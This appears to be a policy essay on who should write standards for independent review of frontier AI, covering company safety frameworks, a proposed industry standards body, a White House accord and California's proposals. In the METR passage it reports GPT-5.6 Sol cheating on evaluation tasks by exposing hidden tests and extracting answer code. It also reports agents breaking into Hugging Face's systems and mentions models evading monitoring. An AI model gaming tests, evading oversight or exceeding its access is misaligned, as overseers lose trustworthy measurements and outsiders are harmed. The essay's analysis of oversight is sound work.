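# Who should write the standards for independent review of frontier AI, and how smaller firms and the public can take part

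## What do review standards decide, and who writes them now?

In an independent review of frontier AI, outsiders check the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the companies that build them. Reviews range from a few days of tests on one model to a long inspection of a firm's records, security and decisions. Reviewers look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, and for behaviour the developer did not intend. Their findings can lead a company to add safeguards or postpone a release.

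In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. But the evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* said the field has no common standards for how reviewers work with the companies or what their reports contain. Developers, governments, licensed private reviewers, formal standards bodies or an independent board could write those standards. Which of them is suited to this depends on what a standard has to decide.

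### Evaluation, verification and audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks, so the threshold rises as the best systems improve. They prefer to measure capability rather than computing power or research spending because capability bears more directly on risk.

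"Evaluation" here means any activity that measures or characterises a model, system or organisation. Verification is narrower and checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in a training run. Auditors do both. They verify the company's claims and judge its systems and practices against stated standards, with access to information that the public does not see.

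An auditor has to reach a judgement and so needs a standard to judge against, whereas an evaluator can simply report a number. Most current work is still evaluation. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Reviews were one-off, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without letting reviewers examine them again.

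### One review, from rule writer to reader

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's model Astra before its public release. Its review shows who does what, and which roles no one fills yet.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own safety policy, sets the level of biological capability at which OpenAI requires safeguards. The rules for conducting the review came from AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted. In older industries, a separate body called an accreditor would then confirm that the reviewer is competent and impartial. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme.

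SecureBio, the reviewer, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for its assessment. According to NPR, SecureBio reduced the scope of the assessment and ultimately received four days. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1. OpenAI, the developer, controlled access to the model and the decision on its release.

Finally, the reader of the report, who may be a customer, an insurer, a regulator or a member of the public, has to decide how far to rely on it. Companies usually publish a "system card" with a new model, but it may contain little about how reviewers reached their results. SecureBio answered AEF-1's questions about test conditions and published the answers, which is how readers know it had about a fifth of the recommended time.

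### The three layers of a standard

The word "standard" refers to three things. An acceptance level sets how much risk is tolerable or what result counts as a pass. A test method specifies how to measure a capability, a risk or a safeguard. Reviewer rules cover the competence, independence, access and reporting duties of the people who measure.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable requires a value judgement. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage describes standards as a mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough", and compares them to limits on contaminants in food. A toxicologist can estimate how many people a given dose will harm, but cannot determine from the data how many is too many. OpenAI reserves its framework for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.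 Likewise, no experiment could show that the threshold should be thousands of people rather than hundreds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to consider what rival models already offer. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company is likely to treat the added risk from its own release as low. That position is coherent, but someone exposed to the total risk could reasonably reject it.

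Test methods are mainly technical. Specialists have to work out whether a benchmark measures what it claims to, whether the answers leaked into the training data, and whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. But testers must also choose which error to guard against. Google DeepMind notes that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing risk, and concludes that evaluations should be conservative. How conservative they should be depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed danger, and people disagree about that.

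Rules for reviewers mix the two kinds of question. They cover technical matters, such as how many days a competent team needs to test a model's biology skills, and non-technical ones, such as how close that team may be to the company. METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it uses their products without paying for all the computing power, shares a research centre with some of their staff, and has people on its own team with close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the systems assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A strict independence rule would therefore exclude some of the people with that expertise, and the rule writer has to decide how much expertise to give up for independence.

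### A scoring choice that decides the outcome

Technical test methods are harder to separate from value-laden acceptance levels than they seem. In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's best-known measure is the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take humans anywhere from a few minutes to a day. Task length is the time a human needs, not how long the model runs.

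Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software set-up. In some tasks it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR could treat these attempts in three ways, which produced very different estimates.

Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. No such rule exists, but a standard might contain one like it.

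| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Extra safeguards under the invented rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the reliable range of the tasks | Yes |

The model, the test runs and the 40-hour limit are the same in every row, and whether the developer has to act depends on one line in the scoring instructions.

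There is a case for each treatment. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to learn whether the model can do the work as set. A regulator worried about loss of control might prefer to count it as success, because getting around restrictions is an ability that matters. Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it sounds, because it left METR without data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval runs to 11,400 hours. Under the usual method, the top of the interval is exactly the 40-hour limit, so a rule writer would have to say whether the central estimate or the upper bound counts.

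METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI, and concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That seems sensible, but it replaces the intended measurement with expert judgement, so who the expert is matters a good deal.

The terms on which the expert works matter too. METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR understood this as a check for confidential material, and it did not lead METR to change its conclusions. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

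### Company frameworks as the default standard

No outside body sets an acceptance level, so developers mostly apply their own. They usually do this through a frontier safety policy, in which a company names the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards and describes how it will respond. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic's first version dates from September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, lists twelve developers with a published policy.

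These documents served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The laws also influence what companies publish. In May 2026 OpenAI released a document on how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements. The document describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

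The frameworks differ even where they address the same concern. All three leading American developers have a trigger for when AI starts doing AI research, because progress could then become too fast for people to supervise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats the threshold as crossed if the company's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI capabilities advance, or seem about to advance, twice as fast as would be expected without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow about 81-fold.

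OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or when it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

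Google DeepMind ties its critical levels to a broader concern that a model's research abilities, if not properly managed, could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks. To judge whether a model is near those levels, Google DeepMind may use formal tests and evidence of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

The consequences differ as much as the triggers. OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's rules let development continue, but the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before external release or high-risk internal use. Anthropic plans security projects, close logging of its own AI development, and risk reports with at least one outside reviewer. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to meeting them alone.

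Critics have singled out OpenAI's version. A forum essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that a fivefold speed-up would let about three years' worth of progress build up before the trigger fires, and contrasts this with Anthropic's factor of two. The three-year figure assumes that "several months" means about seven. OpenAI doesn't specify a number, which the essay also criticizes. The comparison of five with two is loose too, because OpenAI counts calendar time per model generation and Anthropic counts the overall rate of progress. The essay proposes halting when METR's time horizon passes two months, with an independent body as judge. The call for an independent judge is harder to dismiss than the two-month threshold, which looks premature after the Sol evaluation because two months of full-time work is roughly 350 hours, well outside the range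 in which METR trusts its tasks.

AI companies currently judge the safety of their own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the framework's latest revision but finds that external accountability remains limited. Anthropic argues that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

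The rules a company applies to itself do sometimes produce results it doesn't want. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Two weeks earlier, though, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework.

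Companies can also quickly revise both the wording and the substance of their rules. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. In April, it clarified its AI research threshold after readers pointed out unclear wording. Early versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional form of that promise, arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. The argument has some force, but Anthropic was loosening a commitment that it was itself bound by.

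### What the AI Assurance Levels leave open

Brundage and colleagues have given the most developed account so far of how thorough an outside review could be. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit supports. Their cost figures are loose estimates, and their dates for the upper levels depend on significant investment beginning soon.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
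|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper system access, safety documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
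| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

METR's work on Sol looks closest to AAL-1. METR had remote access to two versions of the model, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. It pointed out that this access can't show whether training is teaching models to evade the company's monitoring, because establishing that requires deep access to internal systems.

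A high assurance level means that an auditor can be very confident in its conclusions, even if it concludes that a company's safeguards are very poor. The levels thus help with test methods and reviewer rules but don't set the acceptance level. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing needs meaningful standards to audit against. They leave it largely open who must meet which level. They recommend AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, perhaps those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Their scheme mostly doesn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

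The paper's preferred system is private auditors under public oversight. Several of its authors work for organisations that review AI systems, such as METR, and those organisations would gain work under this system. The proposal may still be right, but their stake in it is a reason to want someone else to settle the questions it leaves open.

### Speed, expertise and legitimacy

Whoever writes review standards must be able to revise them quickly, as the Sol case shows. A scoring method that had worked for earlier models stopped giving usable results when one model cheated more than its predecessors. A body that needs years to amend a test will often be enforcing one that no longer gives usable results.

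The expertise to notice and repair such a failure is scarce. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The companies under review hold much of the relevant knowledge.

A rule is legitimate when the people it affects, including those who disagree with it, have reason to accept it. Technical skill cannot make a limit on acceptable risk legitimate, because the people who bear the risk have as much standing as the engineers to say how much is too much. Company frameworks do well on speed and expertise but are weakest on legitimacy, since the firm that wrote the limit also decides whether it has crossed it and may change it afterwards.

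## Should the leading developers write the standards together?

The companies that wrote the first frontier safety policies could merge them into a common standard, which no single company could then loosen. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a body that might do this, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would be a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or funds to write and apply rules for its own members. American brokers and nuclear operators have regulated themselves this way for decades, but they have had a government regulator behind them, and SAFA would start without one.

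### What the companies have confirmed

The plan goes back to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He expected most of the money to come from industry because the organisation would need to attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It could be a public-private partnership or resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. Either way, he wanted it to have American backing, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

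On 15 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. A working group had met several times since July, according to *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong news service etnet, so the body did not begin as a response to the 12 September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. He added that the leading developers must set up a standards body even if the US government does not support it.

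### What unnamed sources have described

Most other details, including the name, come from one article, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September 2026), which relied on people familiar with the matter. Many outlets repeated the story, but that doesn't confirm it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that her outlet had not verified it independently. The three companies reportedly hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

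SAFA would have four main jobs, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026). It would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also define how the developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice.

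That last job could involve setting acceptance levels. The three companies use different triggers for when AI starts doing AI research. To agree on a shared definition, they would have to decide how much acceleration is tolerable before a company must act, and they would be deciding for everyone exposed to the result.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. If SAFA took on testing, it would write the tests, run them on its founders' models and probably depend on those founders for its budget.

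The reported candidates to lead SAFA come from both parties and from inside the field:

- **Chief executive:** Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden.
- **Chair:** Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the venture capitalist David Friedberg.
- **Scientific adviser:** Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

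Accounts differ on how far the recruiting had gone. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李佳 (2026) wrote in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same article, that the group had not formally contacted some people on the list and that some might no longer be under consideration.

The two scientific candidates are well qualified, but both hold other posts that could conflict with the role. Barnes runs one of the best-known reviewers and would advise a body that sets the qualifications for reviewers. Christiano would have ties to a founding company and to the government's testing centre. These ties need not disqualify them, but SAFA would need rules on when an adviser must step aside.

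### Who falls inside the first round

SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models and so need assessment. According to 李佳, the working group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers. SAFA's standards could still apply to them later if their models reached the capability threshold. The group had not decided who could become a member.

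A small developer might be relieved to miss the first round of assessments, and missing it is not the same as having no seat in writing the standards. But a developer whose model crosses the threshold in 2028, for example, could face tests, reporting duties and auditor qualifications that its competitors wrote two years earlier. Some people in the industry told The Information that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for open-source developers to take part in writing standards.

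### How federal oversight dropped out of the plan

The three companies first wanted an industry body under federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the order stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration, while 李佳 points to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Both could be true, since the two chief executives' objections may well have influenced officials.

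The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus within the industry before the government became involved, which is hard when two of the largest companies object to the idea. This condition gives the objectors close to a veto over federal oversight, but it does not stop three willing companies from going ahead without the government. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had suggested that the industry and the administration might soon converge on a regulator modelled on FINRA. By late September, the companies had kept that model but without the government's involvement, although some of their representatives still hoped for a relationship with Washington later.

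### What the Frontier Model Forum already does

The industry already has a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how its members assess dangerous capabilities and choose safeguards, funds outside safety research, and gives members a channel for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. Its August 2025 report on third-party assessment treats outside review as a supplement to a developer's own testing, not a substitute for it.

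The Forum's reports are advisory, so members can ignore them without penalty, and the Forum does not decide whether a model may be released. SAFA's backers reportedly want a body with more power that could take part in testing directly. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would help much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new institution. That doubt seems fair until someone explains what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules.

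### The White House Accord and its deadlines

While SAFA was taking shape, the administration got a broader group of companies to sign something weaker. This was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which contains the six companies' pledge to work with an external auditor and which President Trump signed too. It is a one-page document with four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and behaviour of its models during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
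2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no legal duty, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The signatories also left open what an auditor must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that they chose no common auditor or single test method, but agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

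The first deadlines came from a meeting on 3 December between the companies and the administration's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the main terms of the statement the White House published afterwards.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
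|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will put technical controls on model behaviour in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

For the second item, the companies promised a "roadmap and timeline" by the end of December rather than working controls, according to a longer quotation from the statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

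The auditor is, oddly, due a month before the standards, but it could use January to learn how the company works. The phrase "minimum internal standards" matters more, because the quoted terms don't make clear whether all six companies would share one minimum or each would write its own. If each wrote its own, an auditor could truthfully report that a company met its standard, and readers still wouldn't know whether the standard was any good.

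### How FINRA makes a rule

Both Hassabis and the planners of SAFA took FINRA as their model. FINRA is a private organisation that lives mainly on fees from the firms it oversees, and it writes rules for more than 3,000 of them. Its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act, which also gives a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), control over what FINRA does with it. An ordinary rule goes through these steps:

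1. FINRA's staff identify a problem, draft a response and consult advisory committees, which include people from member firms.
2. The board of governors considers the draft. For a significant change, FINRA usually publishes it and invites comments from the public.
3. FINRA revises the draft and files it with the SEC, explaining its purpose, its legal basis and its likely effect on competition.
4. The SEC publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment again.
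5. The SEC has 45 days from publication, which it can extend to 90, to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings. With proceedings, the limit is 240 days.
6. The SEC approves the rule only if it is consistent with the Act, which prohibits unfair discrimination between brokers and unnecessary burdens on competition.

Some filings, such as those on fees and certain interpretations of existing rules, take effect immediately, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. It can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

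FINRA's board has more public governors than industry governors, and the public governors cannot have significant business ties to the industry. The by-laws also divide the elected industry seats by firm size, with three for small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large ones, so small firms are represented even though they can be outvoted.

A broker that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine, suspend or expel it. The broker can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not lawfully exercise such power without government supervision. So if Congress made SAFA's rules compulsory, it would probably have to have a public agency supervise SAFA too.

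### How nuclear operators police each other

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. They had learned that one badly run plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them.

INPO works mainly by peer review. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities visits a plant, watches operators at work and compares what it sees with INPO's performance objectives. The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers, and INPO rates the plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, which is uncomfortable for those whose plants rank lowest. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO, and a poor rating can raise their premiums.

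INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential. This encourages staff to talk openly about mistakes, but people living near a plant cannot read what the reviewers found. They rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that sets binding rules, inspects plants itself and can shut a plant down.

The case of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows how much INPO depends on the NRC. INPO had pressed the utility for years to improve the plant's poor performance, but the utility hadn't changed enough. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism of the utility's management to the utility's board, and the top executives left. Peer pressure worked much better once the plant was losing money because of the NRC's order.

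| Feature | FINRA | INPO | SAFA, according to reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers dealing with the public | All operators of US commercial reactors | Undecided |
| Government check on the rules | SEC approval | Separate, binding NRC rules | None |
| Outsiders on the board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Mainly industry executives | No reserved public seats known |
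| Pressure to comply | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Peer ratings and insurance costs | No known penalties |
| Regulator that can step in | SEC | NRC | None with comparable powers |

SAFA's planners may still add some of these features. But an eminent outsider as chair would not be a substitute for public governors, because one person can't represent everyone who bears the risk, and that person would owe the appointment to the founders.

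The founders could write public seats into SAFA's by-laws right away, but they cannot create a government regulator like the SEC or the NRC. They also lack the conditions that helped INPO. In 1979 most utilities had local monopolies, so they could show their problems to an engineer from another utility without losing customers. AI developers compete for customers and staff, and a reviewer from a rival company would see what the host wants to hide. An AI version of INPO would probably need independent reviewers instead of peers.

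### What the developers' expertise is good for

The leading developers have the strongest case for writing standards on test methods, because they know how their models behave in training, which safeguards have failed, and how a model can exploit a test. METR found that its usual time estimate was unreliable for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated. Engineers at several developers may already have seen similar behaviour in their own models by then. A joint body could collect those cases and agree on a scoring rule in weeks. Common rules for incident reports would also help reviewers, who can't compare incidents that each company describes in its own way.

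FINRA's full procedure would be too slow for AI review standards. The SEC can take 240 days to decide on a rule, and by then the next generation of models might have made a scoring rule obsolete. FINRA's faster route would fit better, because technical changes would take effect at once and a public agency could suspend them.

However, companies do not always move quickly together. The working group had been meeting since July, and by late September it had not settled SAFA's membership, its enforcement powers or whether it would run tests. The accord went faster partly because its signatories left the difficult questions for later meetings. Any body that needs rivals to agree will tend to postpone the issues that divide them. Antitrust law also limits what competitors may agree on.

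The companies' expertise gives them much less claim to set acceptance levels or rules for reviewers. A developer has an interest in a limit that its next model will pass and in reviewers who are easy to work with. Hassabis seems to accept part of this. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August to spend more time on policy, and in December he told an audience at Buckingham Palace that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

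### The risk of capture

Capture occurs when a rule-writing body comes to favour the interests of those it is meant to check. This can happen to a regulator over years, but SAFA's founders would be in charge from the first day. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they would protect. Gomez competes with these companies, but his questions are still relevant.

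AI Central's opinion piece *Incumbent Advantage* similarly argues that the accord's signatories already run all four layers of control, and so have written rules they can meet at no extra cost. If Congress turned the accord into law, it argues, smaller and open-weight developers would have to build those controls from scratch. The piece also reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has called the companies' safety campaign a strategy for locking out competitors.

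The December deadlines weaken part of this argument. If every signatory already had an external auditor in the accord's sense, it would be strange to give them until the end of the year to hire one. Commissioning a few days of model tests is also much less than having an auditor examine a company's controls. The argument is more convincing about how little the companies promised. Earlier in September, Anthropic had committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman had said OpenAI would do the same. The accord requires only that each company work with an auditor and sets no level of access.

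SAFA's reported scope also doesn't quite fit the cartel theory, because companies that wanted to burden their rivals would be unlikely to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round. The more plausible danger is that the three founders, without meaning to harm anyone, will base definitions, tests and auditor qualifications on their own closed models and internal procedures, and that these choices will be hard to change by the time others have to follow them.

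### Zuckerberg's and Huang's objections

Zuckerberg opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta holds, in ETV Bharat's paraphrase, that no single public or private body should govern AI and that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Huang sees safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve and fears that regulation would slow innovation. He has dismissed predictions that AI could destroy humanity as "not grounded on science".

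Both men have commercial reasons for their views, as do the three companies behind SAFA. Zuckerberg's argument against common standards still has some merit. If every reviewer had to use one scoring method and that method failed, as METR's did with Sol, they would all be wrong at once. Companies that use different methods can expose each other's mistakes. A company that answers for its own product also can't excuse a failure by showing that it passed the industry's test.

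Huang is right that engineers have to build most of the protection. Following a standard won't keep a model contained if the software meant to isolate it has a security flaw. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Preventing a repeat requires better isolation and monitoring as well as better rules.

But the same incident shows the limits of both positions. Hugging Face had not developed the model or agreed to the test as a customer, and it had no say in how OpenAI weighed the risk. However good its engineers are, a company acting alone has too little reason to prevent mistakes when much of the damage falls on outsiders.

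The accord is closer to Zuckerberg's view than to Hassabis's. It starts from the position that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and Zuckerberg welcomed it as "a significant positive step". Because he supports outside auditors, the two camps are closer than the September arguments suggested, but they still disagree about whether those auditors should apply a common standard.

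### Whether private rules delay public ones

A voluntary body could help prepare for legislation. The accord's signatories acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Lawmakers could draw on SAFA's rules, as they already have on the companies' own safety policies. This would give the rules legal force, but it would also write the founders' choices about risk into law unless lawmakers reconsidered them.

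A voluntary body could also give Congress a reason not to regulate. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the administration presented the accord, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Brokers and nuclear operators had less opportunity to use self-regulation this way, because the SEC and the NRC existed before FINRA and INPO. SAFA would come before any such regulator, so its founders could tell Congress that the industry was already handling the matter.

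## Should governments write the standards?

Unlike SAFA's founders, a government can force companies to follow a standard they object to, and voters can replace the government that wrote it. California has gone furthest towards setting binding standards for frontier AI. In November 2026 its Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends that the state set baseline standards instead of leaving them to the companies. These recommendations are not yet binding. The public bodies that know how to test frontier models are also small.

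### California's case for state standards

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety plans, two years after he vetoed tougher rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Neither candidate to succeed him would commit to his proposals at the time (CalMatters, *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines*, 2026). AI agents had recently attacked governments, banks and private companies. Newsom convened four outside experts as advisers, including Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI.

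The argument for state standards is that developers have a conflict of interest when they set their own. California's current law, SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but the developer chooses its own risk thresholds. A company can obey the law while following a weak framework. In the Governor of California's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom likens self-regulation to a fox guarding a henhouse. The comparison is unfair to companies that have tightened their rules voluntarily, but a company that sets its own limit can also loosen it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

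If the legislature adopted the recommendations, large developers would have to:

- meet the state's minimum standards for safety, security and transparency throughout training, development and deployment;
- give licensed outside reviewers continuing access, and let them send unredacted findings to the state;
- show that they can shut down their models in an emergency;
- report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days;
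- disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

California could also cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The developer could challenge the order in court, and the state would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

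### How the state would draw on other standards

California would set minimum standards, and licensed reviewers would turn them into test procedures. The state's standards would also refer to national and international ones, CalMatters reported.

Lawmakers usually refer to an outside standard in one of two ways. They can adopt a particular edition, which keeps the decision with them but ties the law to a text that may soon be out of date. Or they can require companies to follow whatever edition is current, which helps the law keep up with the technology but lets an outside committee change what the law requires. Courts sometimes reject this second approach as an improper transfer of lawmaking power.

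According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the agency cites one private group, Guidelight AI Standards, with approval. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and strongly supports the plan, thinks Guidelight has produced the best draft of what minimum standards could look like. Borrowing a good draft would save the state time, but officials would still have to ask whether Californians accept its limits on risk, since nobody elected Guidelight to choose those limits.

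The plan covers only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. This definition sets how severe an event must be, but a full acceptance level would also need to set how likely such an event can be before a model fails review. The plan does not cover discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health, but it argues that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to check for other harms later.

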